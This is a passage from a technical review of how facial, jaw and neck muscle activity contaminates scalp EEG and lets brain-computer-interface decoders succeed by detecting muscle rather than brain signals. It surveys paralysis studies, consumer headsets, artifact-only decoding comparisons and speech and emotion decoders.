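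The increase in power near the vertex was small, and the researchers detected it statistically by calculating R², the share of the variation in power that the contraction accounts for. R² matters more for a classifier than the size of the increase, because a small difference between two conditions is useful if it occurs on nearly every trial.

Muscle activity can also hide the brain signal that a decoder should detect. Movement normally weakens the mu and beta rhythms over the sensorimotor cortex. Goncharova and colleagues saw this drop when participants raised their eyebrows but not when they clenched their jaws, probably because muscle activity from the temples had spread to the centre of the scalp and covered it. A decoder that looks for a drop in power there may therefore receive a rise, even though the brain rhythm has weakened.

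Ten of the participants also contracted the forehead muscle harder. At 70% of maximum and above, the muscle's activity appeared at every frequency from 0 to 200 Hz at every electrode on the front half of the scalp. Its peak frequency rose from 20–25 Hz in weak contractions to 35–38 Hz in strong ones.

Muscle activity varied widely between people. The temple muscle's beta peak lay anywhere between 13 and 34 Hz. It was sharp in most individuals, but averaging over many people made it look like a broad hump. Six of the 25 people produced muscle waves that resembled a beta rhythm from the brain. The effects of jaw clenching were symmetrical in ten people, stronger on the left in eight and stronger on the right in seven. Researchers therefore have no single muscle pattern to look for and subtract, but a headset that trains on its own user can learn whatever pattern that user produces.

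### Muscle activity in a relaxed face

Few people hold a 15% contraction throughout an EEG session, but a relaxed face still produces electrical activity. Twelve of the 25 participants in the study by Goncharova and colleagues showed rhythmic muscle spikes at rest, usually at a single electrode on the side of the head.

Yilmaz, Ungan and colleagues (2014), in *Interference of tonic muscle activity on the EEG*, traced such signals to individual motor units. They inserted fine wires into the left temple muscle of nine relaxed men and, in six of them, found units that fired spontaneously, about 16 times a second on average. They then averaged about 1,000 stretches of EEG, each taken around a firing, so that anything unrelated to the unit cancelled out. Of the 17 units, 12 left a measurable trace in the EEG. The trace was usually largest at the electrode just above the wires, but some traces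 reached the other side of the head. The traces appeared at all electrodes at the same instant, which means that tissue had conducted the voltage directly, without a nerve pathway.

These units were probably keeping the mouth closed. When the men let their jaws drop, all but two of the units stopped firing.

Averaging a thousand stretches can reveal a very small signal, so this experiment doesn't show how large the muscles' total contribution is. Measuring that requires recordings from the same person with and without muscle activity. A group at Flinders University in Adelaide obtained them by giving volunteers cisatracurium, a drug that paralyses the muscles but leaves the person conscious, while a machine breathed for them. In their first experiment, published in 2007, two people did mental tasks both unparalysed and with every muscle except those of one arm exposed to the drug. Above 20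 Hz, power was 10 to 200 times lower during paralysis.

The group later extended the experiment to six people. In *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings*, Pope, Lewis and colleagues (2022) compared the power in each frequency band before and during paralysis, while the volunteers rested with their eyes closed. Below 20 Hz there was little difference. In the beta band, power was about twice as high before paralysis as during it, and more than twice as high away from the centre of the scalp. From 50 to 100 Hz, muscle activity exceeded brain activity by a factor of 5 to 200 over much of the scalp.

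If power is r times as high with working muscles as without, muscle supplies 1 − 1/r of that power. This is half at a ratio of 2 and 90% at a ratio of 10. Muthukumaraswamy gives the ratio in the group's early experiments as about 5 at 40 Hz and 10 at 80 Hz.

This calculation assumes that paralysis leaves the brain's own activity unchanged, which is only roughly true. Alpha power at the back of the head was higher during paralysis, and Pope and colleagues suggest that the volunteers were more relaxed by then. But relaxation probably doesn't explain why fast activity fell by such a large factor, or why it fell most at the electrodes nearest the muscles.

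The small number of people is a more serious weakness. The group has repeatedly used the same recordings, so all those papers depend on data from six people, who were members of the research unit and their colleagues. They rested their heads on a recliner during the recordings, and the neck muscles probably contribute more in someone who sits upright at a desk.

Muthukumaraswamy also reports that muscle activity at electrodes near the temples can reach about 100 microvolts, while fast brain activity can be smaller than 1 microvolt. In the linear model of the previous section, the contribution of a feature with 100 times the amplitude grows 10,000 times as fast. This comparison is extreme because it sets strong muscle activity against weak brain activity. Researchers can also easily spot and discard bursts of 100 microvolts, but smaller bursts pass this screening.

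### Mental tasks change muscle activity

A decoder can use a muscle signal, however large, only if it differs between the classes, so the Flinders group's second finding is the more important one. In *Thinking activates EMG in scalp electrical recordings*, Whitham, Lewis and colleagues (2008) recorded 98 people aged 7 to 80, and four others under paralysis, during mental tasks. Fast activity increased during the tasks in the people with working muscles, but average gamma power did not change significantly in the paralysed volunteers. With only four paralysed people, the experiment could have missed a modest change in brain activity, but most of the increase in the others evidently came from muscle.

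Muscle activity is a confound for any decoder that has to tell a task from rest, even when participants do not clench deliberately or know that they have tensed anything.

The effect of muscle activity on the recording depends on the electrode. In the frequency range that Whitham and colleagues analysed, muscle supplied 93% of the power at T8, on the right side of the head above the ear, and 33% at Cz, at the vertex. If a task raises muscle power by 10%, total power at T8 rises by 9.3%, and power from the brain would have to more than double to produce the same rise. At Cz, total power rises by 3.3%, which an increase of about 5% in power from the brain would match.

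Some members of the group had earlier reached a different conclusion. In 2004, they reported that tasks such as reading and subtraction raised gamma power in 20 people, in some cases fivefold, and they attributed the increase to the cortex.

Whitham and colleagues found no relationship between task difficulty and muscle activity, although they had expected harder tasks to produce more. Activity was higher when a task required people to move their limbs or eyes. This suggests that some decoders are more at risk of relying on muscle activity than others. The risk should be highest for a decoder that separates "push" from neutral, because muscle activity should differ most between a task and rest. It should be lower for one that separates hard sums from easy ones, as long as people answer both in the same way. However, that inference rests on group averages, and a decoder trained on one person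 who frowns at hard sums could still use the muscle activity from the frown.

Muscle activity is also less of a risk for decoders that use brain responses occurring at a fixed time after a stimulus. Averaging many such responses largely cancels out muscle activity that is not synchronized with the stimulus. In five volunteers recorded by the Flinders group, the averaged response to an unusual tone in a series of regular ones looked much the same with and without paralysis. However, muscle activity had obscured three of four gamma responses whose timing varied from trial to trial. Averaging also does not remove activity from muscles that respond to the stimulus itself. For example, Muthukumaraswamy describes how a light flashing 14 to 18 times a second makes the forehead muscles contract in time with the flashes.

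Telling participants to keep a straight face reduces muscle activity in the EEG but does not remove it. For *Affection of facial artifacts caused by micro-expressions on electroencephalography signals*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed cheerful videos to 68 young people and asked them to hide their reactions. A supervisor watched each face on a monitor and cut the participant's payment if an expression showed. A high-speed camera still recorded 806 expressions that lasted half a second or less. By testing whether facial movement helped to predict the EEG that followed, the researchers estimated that muscle artifacts from these expressions affected 11.5% of the EEG signals on average, mostly at the front and sides of the head. Cleaning the signals reduced the estimate to 3.7%.

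Some of that link may not come from muscle, since a funny scene can cause both a suppressed smile and a response in the brain. Because the two can occur together, it is difficult to train a decoder to recognise amusement from the brain response alone.

The same problem can arise when the label is a diagnosis. Pope and colleagues suggest that differences in muscle activity between groups of patients may explain why studies of fast EEG activity in psychosis disagree. None of the recent papers they reviewed on the subject relied only on properly cleaned recordings from the central scalp below 30 Hz. If patients tense their faces more than the comparison group, a classifier could separate the two groups by muscle activity alone.

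### Where consumer headsets place their electrodes

Sabio, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review on the use of consumer-grade EEG devices for research*, found 916 studies that used such devices. Emotiv headsets accounted for 68% of device use and the NeuroSky MindWave for 25%. The three headsets below have most of their electrodes at the front of the head, or all of them at the front and sides:

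| Headset | Electrodes | Position | Readings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotiv EPOC | 14 | 8 around the frontal lobes | 128 (later models up to 256) |
| InteraXon Muse | 4 | AF7 and AF8 above the eyes, TP9 and TP10 by the ears | 256 |
| NeuroSky MindWave | 1 | Fp1 on the forehead | 512 |

In two-thirds of the participants tested by Goncharova and colleagues, forehead muscle activity was strongest at the front edge of the scalp, usually at Fp1 or AF8. The MindWave's only electrode is at Fp1, and one of the Muse's four is at AF8. Neither device has an electrode near the vertex, where muscle contributes least. Manufacturers have good reason to choose these positions, because gel-free electrodes make better contact with bare skin than with hair.

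The original EPOC's lower sampling rate gives little protection against muscle activity. At 128 readings a second, the headset can represent frequencies up to 64 Hz, which includes the forehead muscle's whole peak and more than half of the range in which the temple muscle is strongest.

Some researchers use the muscle signals on purpose. In their review, Sabio and colleagues describe one of the two earliest studies of a brain-computer interface with a consumer headset. In that 2010 study, people trained for three weeks to move a robotic arm using only facial movements. Sabio and colleagues count this system as a brain-computer interface, along with systems that use imagined movement, so a long list of successful applications does not show how many depended on brain signals.

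### What Emotiv says about muscle signals

Emotiv agrees that its frontal electrodes pick up signals from the facial muscles. According to *Facial Expression Detections*, it uses these signals to recognise blinks, winks, raised eyebrows, frowns, smiles and clenched teeth.

Emotiv says that it filters out muscle signals before it interprets brain activity, and that it uses features of the brain signal that muscles affect less. It also says that its measures of emotional state, such as frustration and engagement, use no muscle input and sometimes shut down when the data are too corrupted. However, it claims only that filtering gives "a better chance" of seeing the brain signal, and it does not report how much muscle activity remains.

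The paralysis recordings are a benchmark for such claims. Pope and colleagues had 115 usable electrodes and knew what each volunteer's EEG looked like without muscle activity, yet no cleaning method they tried restored the beta and gamma bands across the whole scalp. A headset with 14 electrodes is unlikely to do better at the same frequencies. Emotiv's software could avoid much of the problem by relying on lower frequencies, where there is less muscle activity.

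Emotiv recommends that users relax while training its mental commands. It says that if the training data are perfectly calm, the commands will keep working when the user makes facial movements, because the classifier contains only brain signals. Calm training does make a shortcut less likely, but users can't stop all electrical activity in their facial muscles by relaxing, as the resting motor units in the study by Yilmaz and colleagues show. Muscle activity can also disrupt a classifier that has learned only from brain activity, and so has not taken a shortcut, because its electrodes still pick up muscle. For example, if the classifier outputs "push" when beta power falls, a user who clenches their jaw will raise beta power and the command will fail, whatever the brain is doing.

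Tests of how well headsets work as controllers don't show whether they respond to brain or muscle activity. In 2016, Maskeliunas et al. asked ten people to blink, concentrate and relax while wearing an EPOC or a MindWave. The EPOC recognised more than 75% of blinks and the MindWave fewer than 50%. The EPOC was also about 9% more accurate at telling concentration from relaxation. Blinks are artifacts, so the first result isn't a measure of brain activity. Furrowed brows during concentration could have contributed to the second.

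Sabio and colleagues, whose affiliations include Emotiv, write that researchers have validated consumer devices for a broad range of uses. Such validation often means comparing a headset with laboratory equipment. In one study that Maskeliunas et al. cite, researchers recorded children with an EPOC and a laboratory system at the same time, and the two agreed fairly well on the brain's averaged response to an unexpected sound (an intraclass correlation of 0.67 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement). This agreement shows that the headset records much the same signal as the laboratory system, but it does not separate brain activity from muscle activity, because both devices would record the muscle activity from a clenched jaw.

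### Devices announced or launched in 2026

The American company Neurable launched the Neurable One headphones in October 2026. According to Leong (2026), in *Neurable Launches $499 AI Headphones That Read Brain Waves*, they have 12 EEG sensors in the ear pads and track focus and mental fatigue. The pads sit close to the area where Whitham and colleagues found that muscle supplied 93% of fast activity. Focused work is a mental task, so fast activity around the ears should increase during it even if the brain's contribution stays the same. How much this affects the headphones depends on which frequencies Neurable's software uses and how it treats muscle signals.

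Sabi, another American start-up, is developing a cap meant to turn imagined speech into text and plans to show a prototype in January 2027. Its chief executive, Rahul Chhabra, told Forbes that a wired laboratory helmet had transcribed thoughts with up to 77% accuracy in people who had used it for more than two weeks, according to Exame's *Boné que promete ler mentes com IA atrai investimento* (2026). To judge that figure, one would need to know how many words the system chose from, how accurate guessing would have been and whether the users' faces were still. Exame adds that Sabi has yet to demonstrate accuracy in everyday use.

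Jacobs reports in *Typing with your brain* that the cap will have between 70,000 and 100,000 sensors. Chhabra says that this density shows exactly where neural activity is happening. Denser sensors could help separate a source in the temple muscle from one in the cortex beneath it, but they would not weaken the muscle signal at a given sensor. The benefit therefore depends on how the software uses the extra detail.

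Sabi has also collected about 100,000 hours of recordings from 100 volunteers. That much data should help a model find weak brain signals. But more data of the same kind does not remove a confound, and the volunteers may have moved their lips or tongues slightly as they imagined words.

There is a real brain signal for such a device to find. Muthukumaraswamy cites recordings from electrodes inside the skull that show fast activity in the frontal and temporal cortex while people silently repeat words. In scalp recordings, this activity is hard to distinguish from muscle activity because both cover a broad range of frequencies and these parts of the brain lie close to the muscles of the head.

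Neither Jacobs nor Exame mentions a test of how much muscle activity contributes to Sabi's results, though the company may have run one.

### From available to used

A decoder that receives gamma power from the temples gets mostly muscle activity, while one that receives only alpha power from an electrode near the vertex gets little. Even low frequencies are not always free of it. *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* describes a marker of consciousness that muscle activity influenced, although its designers had chosen theta and alpha frequencies to avoid it. A muscle shortcut is therefore available to decoders on many headsets, especially when they compare a task with rest. However, none of the measurements in this section involved examining what a trained decoder had learned, so they cannot show whether a particular decoder uses the shortcut,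 or how high a score muscle activity alone would give.

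## Controlled comparisons: decoding from muscle signals alone

To measure how well muscle activity predicts the label, researchers can train a decoder on muscle activity alone. They choose a part of the recording that should contain little brain activity, such as the electrodes beside the lips, the frequencies where muscle activity dominates, or computed components that resemble muscle activity. They train a decoder on that part, using the same type of model, labels, and split between training and test trials as for the full recording. They then compare its accuracy with chance and with the accuracy of the decoder trained on the full recording.

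If this artifact-only decoder performs at chance, the chosen signals probably offer no shortcut, at least to that type of model with that many trials. If it does about as well as a decoder trained on the full recording, the score on the full recording is no longer good evidence of a brain signal.

### Five movements after a stroke

McDermott, Raggam and colleagues (2021), in *Artifacts in EEG-Based BCI Therapies*, made this comparison with 17 people who had had a stroke more than a year earlier. The patients wore a virtual-reality headset and a 64-electrode cap. They made five movements: moving a paintbrush back and forth, turning a tap, picking up a glass, following a target smoothly with the head, and following a target with quick jumps of the head. The classifier had to identify which movement a patient had made, so chance accuracy was about 20%.

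To separate brain from muscle, the researchers used independent component analysis (ICA), which splits a multi-channel recording into statistically independent sources. A program called ICLabel then rated each source as brain, muscle, eye or something else. From each patient's recording, they kept the ten top-ranked brain components as one dataset and the ten top-ranked muscle and eye components as another. They trained linear classifiers on each dataset, using either the course of the power over the movement or its average:

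| Input | Power over time | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Brain components | 56% | 69% |
| Muscle and eye components | 70% | 81% |
| All components | 78% | 87% |

A classifier trained on seven EMG electrodes on the arm and neck reached 93%.

The artifact components predicted the movement better under both methods, but the brain components also did far better than chance. Some of the brain components' success may still have come from muscle, since they gave their best results in the gamma band (here 26 to 40 Hz), where muscle activity is strong. McDermott and colleagues also applied common spatial patterns to the cleaned data. This method searches for combinations of channels whose strength differs most between classes. In one patient, the strongest pattern was typical of eye movement, even though all ten brain components had looked like brain activity.

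The first method may be flawed, because the paper describes reducing the number of features separately for each movement. Taken literally, this lets the label influence the features before the classifier is tested, which could raise all the scores in that column. The second method has no such step and gives the same ranking.

These movements also made a muscle shortcut unusually easy to learn. Two of the five were head movements, which use the neck muscles. McDermott and colleagues caution that their result may not extend beyond natural movement. Decoders of speech, imagined speech and emotion need separate comparisons.

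### Spoken words and the lips

Adeika and Osuagwu tested speech decoding on a public dataset called "Thinking out loud". Ten people spoke, imagined or visualised the Spanish words for up, down, right and left. Each person spoke each word in about 28 trials. The researchers trained EEGNet on different groups of electrodes, separately for each person. Chance accuracy was 25%, and an individual's score had to reach 33% to be significant.

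| Electrodes | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 at the lips | 74.3% |
| All 8 outside the cap (lips, eyes and earlobes) | 70.7% |
| 4 around the eyes | 62.1% |
| 2 on the earlobes | 47.7% |
| All 128 on the scalp | 42.3% |
| 52 at the edge of the scalp and the temples | 41.8% |
| 40 over the sensorimotor cortex | 35.1% |

The electrodes over the sensorimotor cortex gave the lowest accuracy, when they should have given the highest if the decoder had relied mainly on cortical activity. To check that the procedure did not inflate the scores, Adeika and Osuagwu shuffled the labels and retrained the network 50 times for each of the other electrode groups. Accuracy then averaged about 24%, and no run came close to the accuracy with the real labels.

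The 32-point gap between lips and scalp probably exaggerates the difference in information. The eight outer electrodes include the two at the lips, so they can't contain less information than those two alone, yet the network did worse with all eight. With only about 110 trials per person, extra channels make overfitting easier, and this may have hurt the 128-channel decoder even more.

Standard cleaning did not remove the signal from the scalp. The dataset's creators had already cleaned it with ICA. When Adeika and Osuagwu also discarded trials with unusually large or abrupt voltages, accuracy on the scalp electrodes fell only to 40.8%.

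They then tested frequency bands separately. Brain activity related to speech movements should appear between 8 and 30 Hz, but the three bands in that range gave only 26% to 27% accuracy. The band from 1 to 8 Hz gave 44.6%, more than using all frequencies together. The dataset's creators use frequencies in this range to flag movement artifacts. A decoder restricted to low frequencies avoids much muscle activity, but it can still pick up slow voltage shifts caused by movement.

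### Why spoken words cannot validate a decoder of imagined words

Researchers use spoken words as a positive control for decoding imagined words. They reason that because the pipeline finds the brain's speech signal when people talk, it should be able to find a similar signal when they imagine talking. By this reasoning, they can have more confidence in the result if the pipeline succeeds on imagined words, and can conclude that the signal is weak or absent if it fails.

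But a pipeline that detects only lip movement passes the same control. If it then fails on imagined words, the result is little evidence about the brain, because the pipeline might have missed a brain signal no matter how large. If it succeeds, it might be detecting small lip movements. EEGNet, for example, decoded the spoken words but failed to detect artificial changes in brain rhythms that Adeika and Osuagwu added to each person's recordings.

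Researchers can easily make this mistake because they expect spoken words to decode well, so they see no reason to investigate a high score. Adeika and Osuagwu accepted this result as a passed control for several months. Testing more healthy speakers would not have exposed the problem, since all of them can move their lips. The decoder would fail only with people who can't speak, who are its intended users.

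### Accuracy by frequency

Many datasets contain no muscle channel, but researchers can still train a decoder on one frequency band at a time and see where it does best. Adeika and Osuagwu did this with recordings from a 2020 brain-computer interface competition, in which 15 people imagined five phrases such as "help me" and "thank you". Their logistic regression reached an accuracy of 26.4% at 8–13 Hz, 30.8% at 20–30 Hz, 35.6% at 30–45 Hz and 38.2% at 62–100 Hz, where chance was 20%.

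Muscle activity should produce this pattern, because its share of scalp power grows with frequency. High-frequency brain activity also carries information about speech, but electrodes inside the skull detect it best when people speak aloud. For imagined speech, Adeika and Osuagwu cite intracranial work that points to low-frequency power and links between frequencies.

However, the width of the bands could also explain part of the rise. For a noise-like signal, the random error in a power estimate, as a share of the power, is about

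1/√(W·T),

where W is the width of the band in hertz and T is the length of the trial in seconds. The trials lasted 3.1 seconds, so the error is about 25% for the 5 Hz band from 8 to 13 Hz and 9% for the 38 Hz band from 62 to 100 Hz. A decoder can therefore detect a given percentage change in power more easily in the wider band, whatever the source of that change.

KaraOne, another speech dataset, provides a partial check. Adeika and Osuagwu analysed the two seconds in which 14 people moved their mouths into position for one of seven speech sounds, before they imagined saying it. Accuracy rose from 15.3% at 8–30 Hz to 18.5% at 30–45 Hz and 20.7% at 45–100 Hz, against a chance level of 14.3%. The second band is narrower than the first, so band width can't explain the first increase.

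But KaraOne also contains evidence against a simple muscle explanation. Its dedicated EMG channel alone did worse than the scalp electrodes, and electrodes over the speech-motor areas did about as well as those around the edge of the scalp. A single EMG channel can miss the relevant muscle, so these results don't establish that the signal came from the brain. They do leave the frequency pattern as the only evidence for muscle activity within individuals. When Adeika and Osuagwu tested on people left out of training, they found weak effects both in the frequency bands expected of brain activity and in the eye channels, and they drew no conclusion about the source.

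The test is also uninformative when a decoder performs at chance. For inner speech in "Thinking out loud", accuracy on pairs of words did not rise with frequency, but it was at chance in every band. Adeika and Osuagwu recommend treating a steady rise in accuracy above 30 Hz as contamination until researchers show otherwise. That is a sensible way to assign the burden of proof, but such a rise does not by itself identify the source of the signal.

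### How average referencing spreads a muscle channel

Muscle activity can also reach scalp channels through arithmetic. KaraOne stores 68 channels labelled as EEG, but six of them record something else: two sit behind the ears, two record the eyes, one the heart and one a muscle. In average referencing, a common step in preparing EEG, researchers subtract the mean of all channels from each channel at every instant. If vᵢ is the voltage of channel i and m is that of the EMG channel, the new voltage is

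vᵢ′ = vᵢ − (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₆₇ + m)/68.

Every scalp channel now contains −m/68. If the EMG channel swings by 200 microvolts, each scalp channel changes by about 3 microvolts, while fast brain activity can be smaller than 1 microvolt. Deleting the EMG channel afterwards does not remove this term from the others. Subtracting the mean of the remaining channels then cancels it exactly, because it is the same in all of them.

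Using all 68 channels, Adeika and Osuagwu's classifier distinguished imagined speech from rest with 98.0% accuracy in people left out of training. The EMG channel alone accounted for 98.3% of the accuracy above chance. If chance was 50%, that channel scored about 97%. Anyone who trusted the file's labels could have reported a nearly perfect detector of imagined speech.

In that test, the decoder had direct access to the EMG channel, so the result does not show how much harm the reference does by itself. Another result shows the reference's effect alone. A measure of how theta and beta rhythms vary together over the speech-motor area separated imagined speech from rest with 70.5% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50.3% after Adeika and Osuagwu removed the other channels' contribution to the reference.

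### Imagined syllables

People who imagine speaking may slightly activate their facial muscles. In *Learning to operate an imagined speech Brain-Computer Interface*, Bhadra, Giraud and Marchesotti (2025) recorded two of these muscles while 15 healthy people learned to control a display by imagining the syllables "fo" and "gi". One muscle surrounds the mouth and the other pulls up its corners. The researchers told participants that electrodes were monitoring their faces and that they should not mouth the syllables or move, but also asked them to focus on how pronouncing the syllables would feel.

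On each of five days, participants first imagined the syllables without feedback, and the researchers trained a classifier on the EEG from this offline session. In the online session that followed, a battery on the screen filled up as the classifier's output moved towards the correct syllable. Average control improved from 55% to 70% over the five days.

Bhadra and colleagues then trained classifiers on the two EMG electrodes alone. These did better than chance in both sessions. They beat the classifiers trained on 61 EEG channels in the offline session (p = 0.044) but did worse than them in the online session (p = 0.014). Online accuracy from EEG rose clearly over the five days, while the rise for EMG was not significant (p = 0.11). The researchers concluded that muscle activity had not interfered with learning and that the improvement came from changes in brain activity.

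The online comparison supports them, because the learning slope was also significantly steeper for EEG than for EMG. But the classifier that controlled the battery had learned its rule from the offline session, in which muscle activity was the better predictor. Offline EMG accuracy also rose over the five days. Participants earned a bonus when their offline EEG accuracy improved, so they had a reason to repeat whatever worked, even if they did not know what it was. Participants whose online EMG accuracy improved more also tended to gain more control, though the correlation was not quite significant (r = 0.5, p = 0.058).

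Two electrodes on the right side of the face also can't capture all the muscle activity that contributes to scalp EEG. Muscles in the jaw, tongue and neck could have given the EEG classifier information that the EMG classifier lacked. The EEG classifier's largest gamma weights were for the highest frequencies, up to 70 Hz, and it used signals from the temples for them, which is consistent with muscle activity. It also gave weight to 8 to 16 Hz activity over the left sensorimotor cortex, which suggests a brain source. The participants may well have used both muscle and brain activity.

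### Facial expressions in emotion detectors

Facial expressions can confound emotion detection from EEG, because people who feel amused often smile. Soleymani, Asghari-Esfeden and colleagues examined recordings of 28 people watching short videos in *Analysis of EEG signals and facial expressions for continuous emotion detection* (2016). They selected 239 recordings with visible expressions, and five annotators continuously rated how pleasant the viewer's emotion looked. A neural network's predictions from the positions of facial landmarks had an average correlation of 0.48 with these ratings. The correlation was 0.24 for predictions from EEG, and adding EEG to the facial data did not improve on the facial data alone.

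The comparison favours the face because the annotators had based their ratings on it. Soleymani and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with ratings of how pleasant the videos themselves were meant to be. The face still predicted the ratings better than EEG did, at 0.26 against 0.14.

To test whether the useful part of the EEG came from muscle, they first examined its location and frequencies. The EEG features that predicted emotion largely overlapped with those that facial movement predicted. They then used a Granger causality test, which measures whether adding one signal's past improves predictions of another signal made from its own past. Facial movement helped predict the EEG in 54% of tests, and the EEG helped predict facial movement in 28%. They concluded that most of the emotional information in the EEG came from facial muscles.

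The Granger result is weaker evidence than the overlap. A muscle's electrical activity begins shortly before the skin moves, so muscle activity in the EEG could also help predict facial movement. The 28% therefore can't be treated as the brain's contribution.

Soleymani and colleagues did not rule out that brain activity contributed. When a statistical model already included facial and eye movements, 55% of the EEG features still helped to explain the emotion ratings. But the share was highest in the gamma band, at 81%, as expected if the camera had missed small muscle movements. They also applied their trained models to 13 people who had shown no visible expression during a wedding scene from *Love Actually*. The average emotion predicted from the EEG roughly followed the scene's joyful moments. This suggests that brain activity contributed, but they tested only one scene, which they chose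 for its clear highlights. The viewers' faces may also have moved in ways that were hard to see on video, since Zeng and colleagues recorded hundreds of very brief expressions in people who were trying to hide their reactions.

A classifier can detect pleasant emotion from muscle signals alone. *A Minimal Setup for Spontaneous Smile Quantification Applicable for Valence Detection* reports 76.6% accuracy at recognising highly pleasant stimuli from one channel over the smiling muscle, and cites 72.4% from a study that used one EEG channel. The figures come from separate experiments, so the difference means little, but an EEG decoder could score in that range without using brain signals.

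Some newer methods could make the problem worse. *See the Emotion* (2026) uses synchronised video of the face to train an EEG model, which must also generate a matching emoji. Facial muscle activity is an obvious source of information for that task. One training dataset consists of conversations, in which people also move their mouths to speak. The model was tested on a separate dataset without facial video, but those participants also moved their faces, so their EEG could still contain muscle activity.

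*FDC-Net* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats artifacts as interference and combines their removal with emotion recognition in one system. If such a system learns partly from its emotion score, removing the muscle signal from a smile that predicts the label does not improve that score. *Graph Learning for Cross-Subject, Cross-Population EEG Emotion Decoding* (2026) usefully reports accuracy for separate frequency bands, but leaves tests of whether the decoder needs brain activity to future work.

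### Could have used it, or did use it?

An artifact-only decoder shows what a model can learn from muscle signals alone, but a model trained on the full recording may have learned something else. Suppose that brain and muscle signals each allow 80% accuracy and always lead to the same prediction. A decoder trained on the full recording will then score 80% whether it uses brain signals, muscle signals or both, and the artifact-only decoder will also score 80% in each case.

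Artifact channels also record some brain activity, because electrodes on the earlobes are close to the temporal lobes and those around the eyes are close to the frontal lobes. The earlobe score of 47.7% for spoken words would therefore be ambiguous on its own. But the lip electrodes are farther from the brain and did much better, so muscle is the more likely explanation for the whole pattern.

ICA can leave brain activity in the muscle signal and muscle activity in the brain signal. McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that it can't separate real recordings perfectly, and that more activity may have crossed into one of their datasets than into the other. According to *How Much Data is Enough?* (2024), muscle activity is much harder to isolate with ICA than activity from the eyes or heart, and reference electrodes can't practically cover every muscle involved. Removing a mixed component can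 discard brain activity, while keeping it leaves muscle activity behind. *A Proof-of-Concept Study of Weakly Supervised Labeling of Fine-Grained EEG Components* therefore points out that accuracy may fall after cleaning either because the decoder lost an artifact that varied with the label or because it lost brain signal.

A more direct test is to give muscle signals (EMG) to a decoder already trained on EEG. *Scaling Law in Neural Data* (2024) reports this test on a speech decoder trained with 175 hours of recordings. With EMG in place of EEG, the decoder identified speech much less often but still more often than chance, so it had learned a rule that responded to muscle activity.

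The researchers then retrained the decoder on EEG with EMG from other trials added, so that the added muscle activity did not match the speech. With EMG as input, the retrained decoder's ten best guesses included the correct answer about 3% of the time, close to the 2% expected by chance. With EEG as input, the figure stayed at about 70%.

This is better evidence than an artifact-only score, but it doesn't rule out that the decoder used muscle activity. The EEG still contained the muscle activity from its own trial, which did match the speech. That activity may look different at the scalp than at an EMG electrode, so the decoder could have learned to ignore the added EMG and still use the muscle activity already in the EEG.

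### The dispute over arm movements

Researchers can also ask participants to suppress the artifact. In *On the extraction of purely motor EEG neural correlates*, Bibián, Irastorza-Landa and colleagues (2022) had ten healthy people reach in different directions, both while free to move their head and eyes and while avoiding those movements. A decoder could identify the reaches in the first condition, but its accuracy fell to chance in the second. The researchers warned that earlier studies of arm movements might have decoded artifacts too.

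In *Comment on "On the Extraction of Purely Motor EEG Neural Correlates"* (2022), Ofner, Pereira and colleagues objected to that warning being applied to their 2017 study. Their participants had made single movements, such as bending the elbow or opening the hand, while looking at a fixed cross. There were no targets in different places, so nothing prompted them to move their eyes or head differently for each movement. Estimates of where the signals originated had also pointed to the brain's motor areas, and the group later decoded attempted movements in people with spinal cord injuries.

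Ofner and colleagues also suggested reasons why the decoder might have missed a real brain signal when the head and eyes were still. The decoder used EEG from at least two seconds after participants learned the direction, when the brain's response might have faded. The average reference used only electrodes over the sensorimotor cortex, so subtracting it could have removed a slow signal they all shared. The classifier had 100 features but only 50 trials per direction, and the paper mentioned no penalty to limit overfitting.

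These objections affect only part of the original finding. If the method could not detect the brain signal, its failure in the restricted condition does not show that no such signal exists, as Bibián and colleagues acknowledge. But in that case the method probably did not detect the signal in the unrestricted condition either, so its success there most likely came from head and eye movements. Reaching for something without looking at it is also a different task, so the restriction may have changed brain activity as well as removing artifacts.

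Ofner and colleagues have the stronger case on the 2017 study, because an artifact caused by looking at different targets can't explain the results of an experiment without targets. Other artifacts, including those from the arm movement itself, could still have contributed, and the experiment by Bibián and colleagues does not test for them.

A better control keeps the artifact and removes the movement being decoded. In *Online detection of movement during natural and self-initiated reach-and-grasp actions*, a study from Graz, participants either looked at an object and reached for it or only looked at it. Both conditions included the eye movement, so a decoder that relied on it alone could not reliably tell them apart. The decoder correctly identified 54.1% of the reaches, against a chance level of about 12%.

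### When muscle signals are welcome

A decoder can legitimately use muscle activity for some purposes. McDermott and colleagues argue that informative artifacts can help when a person wants to select letters or steer a wheelchair. The decoder is then meant to detect the user's choice, and a deliberate jaw clench is a valid sign of that choice. Soleymani and colleagues suggest that a headset could use muscle signals to recognise facial expressions without a camera.

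Muscle signals may also help patients who retain some movement. *Uncovering attempted movements of the paralyzed upper limb after stroke* (López-Larraz, Sarasola-Sanz and colleagues, 2025) tested both EEG and EMG for detecting when 35 people with severe arm paralysis tried to move. Bhadra and colleagues suggest that feedback based on facial EMG could help people who can't speak but still have some control over their faces.

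If muscle activity is an acceptable signal, recording it directly usually makes more sense. Classifiers distinguished the stroke patients' movements better with seven EMG electrodes than with 64 EEG electrodes, and recognised spoken words far better with two electrodes at the lips than with 128 on the scalp.

Some experimental stroke treatments aim to deliver a stimulus when the brain is in a particular state. If the decoder responds to muscle activity instead, the stimulus comes at the wrong time, and McDermott and colleagues warn that therapists may not notice because the system appears to work. Improving the decoder's accuracy can make this problem worse. Common spatial patterns raised the best EEG score in their study from 87% to 92%, but the method selects whatever best separates the movements, including any remaining artifacts.

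## Out-of-distribution tests: paralysed volunteers and patients who cannot move

An artifact-only decoder shows how much muscle signals could contribute to a score. To find out what a finished decoder relies on, researchers can test it under conditions in which muscle activity no longer correlates with the label. A new headset, a noisier room or a different day makes the test data differ from the training data, but if people still clench their jaws when they think "push", a decoder that detects clenching will still be right.

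### Why new participants are not enough

Leave-one-subject-out testing evaluates a decoder on people it was not trained on, but muscle activity can still predict the label because people tend to tense similar muscles in the same task. The muscle channel in KaraOne, for instance, worked almost perfectly on people left out of training. The test gives some protection only where muscle habits differ between people. A decoder that relied on one temple would lose accuracy on new participants, because jaw clenching affects the left side more in some people and the right side more in others.

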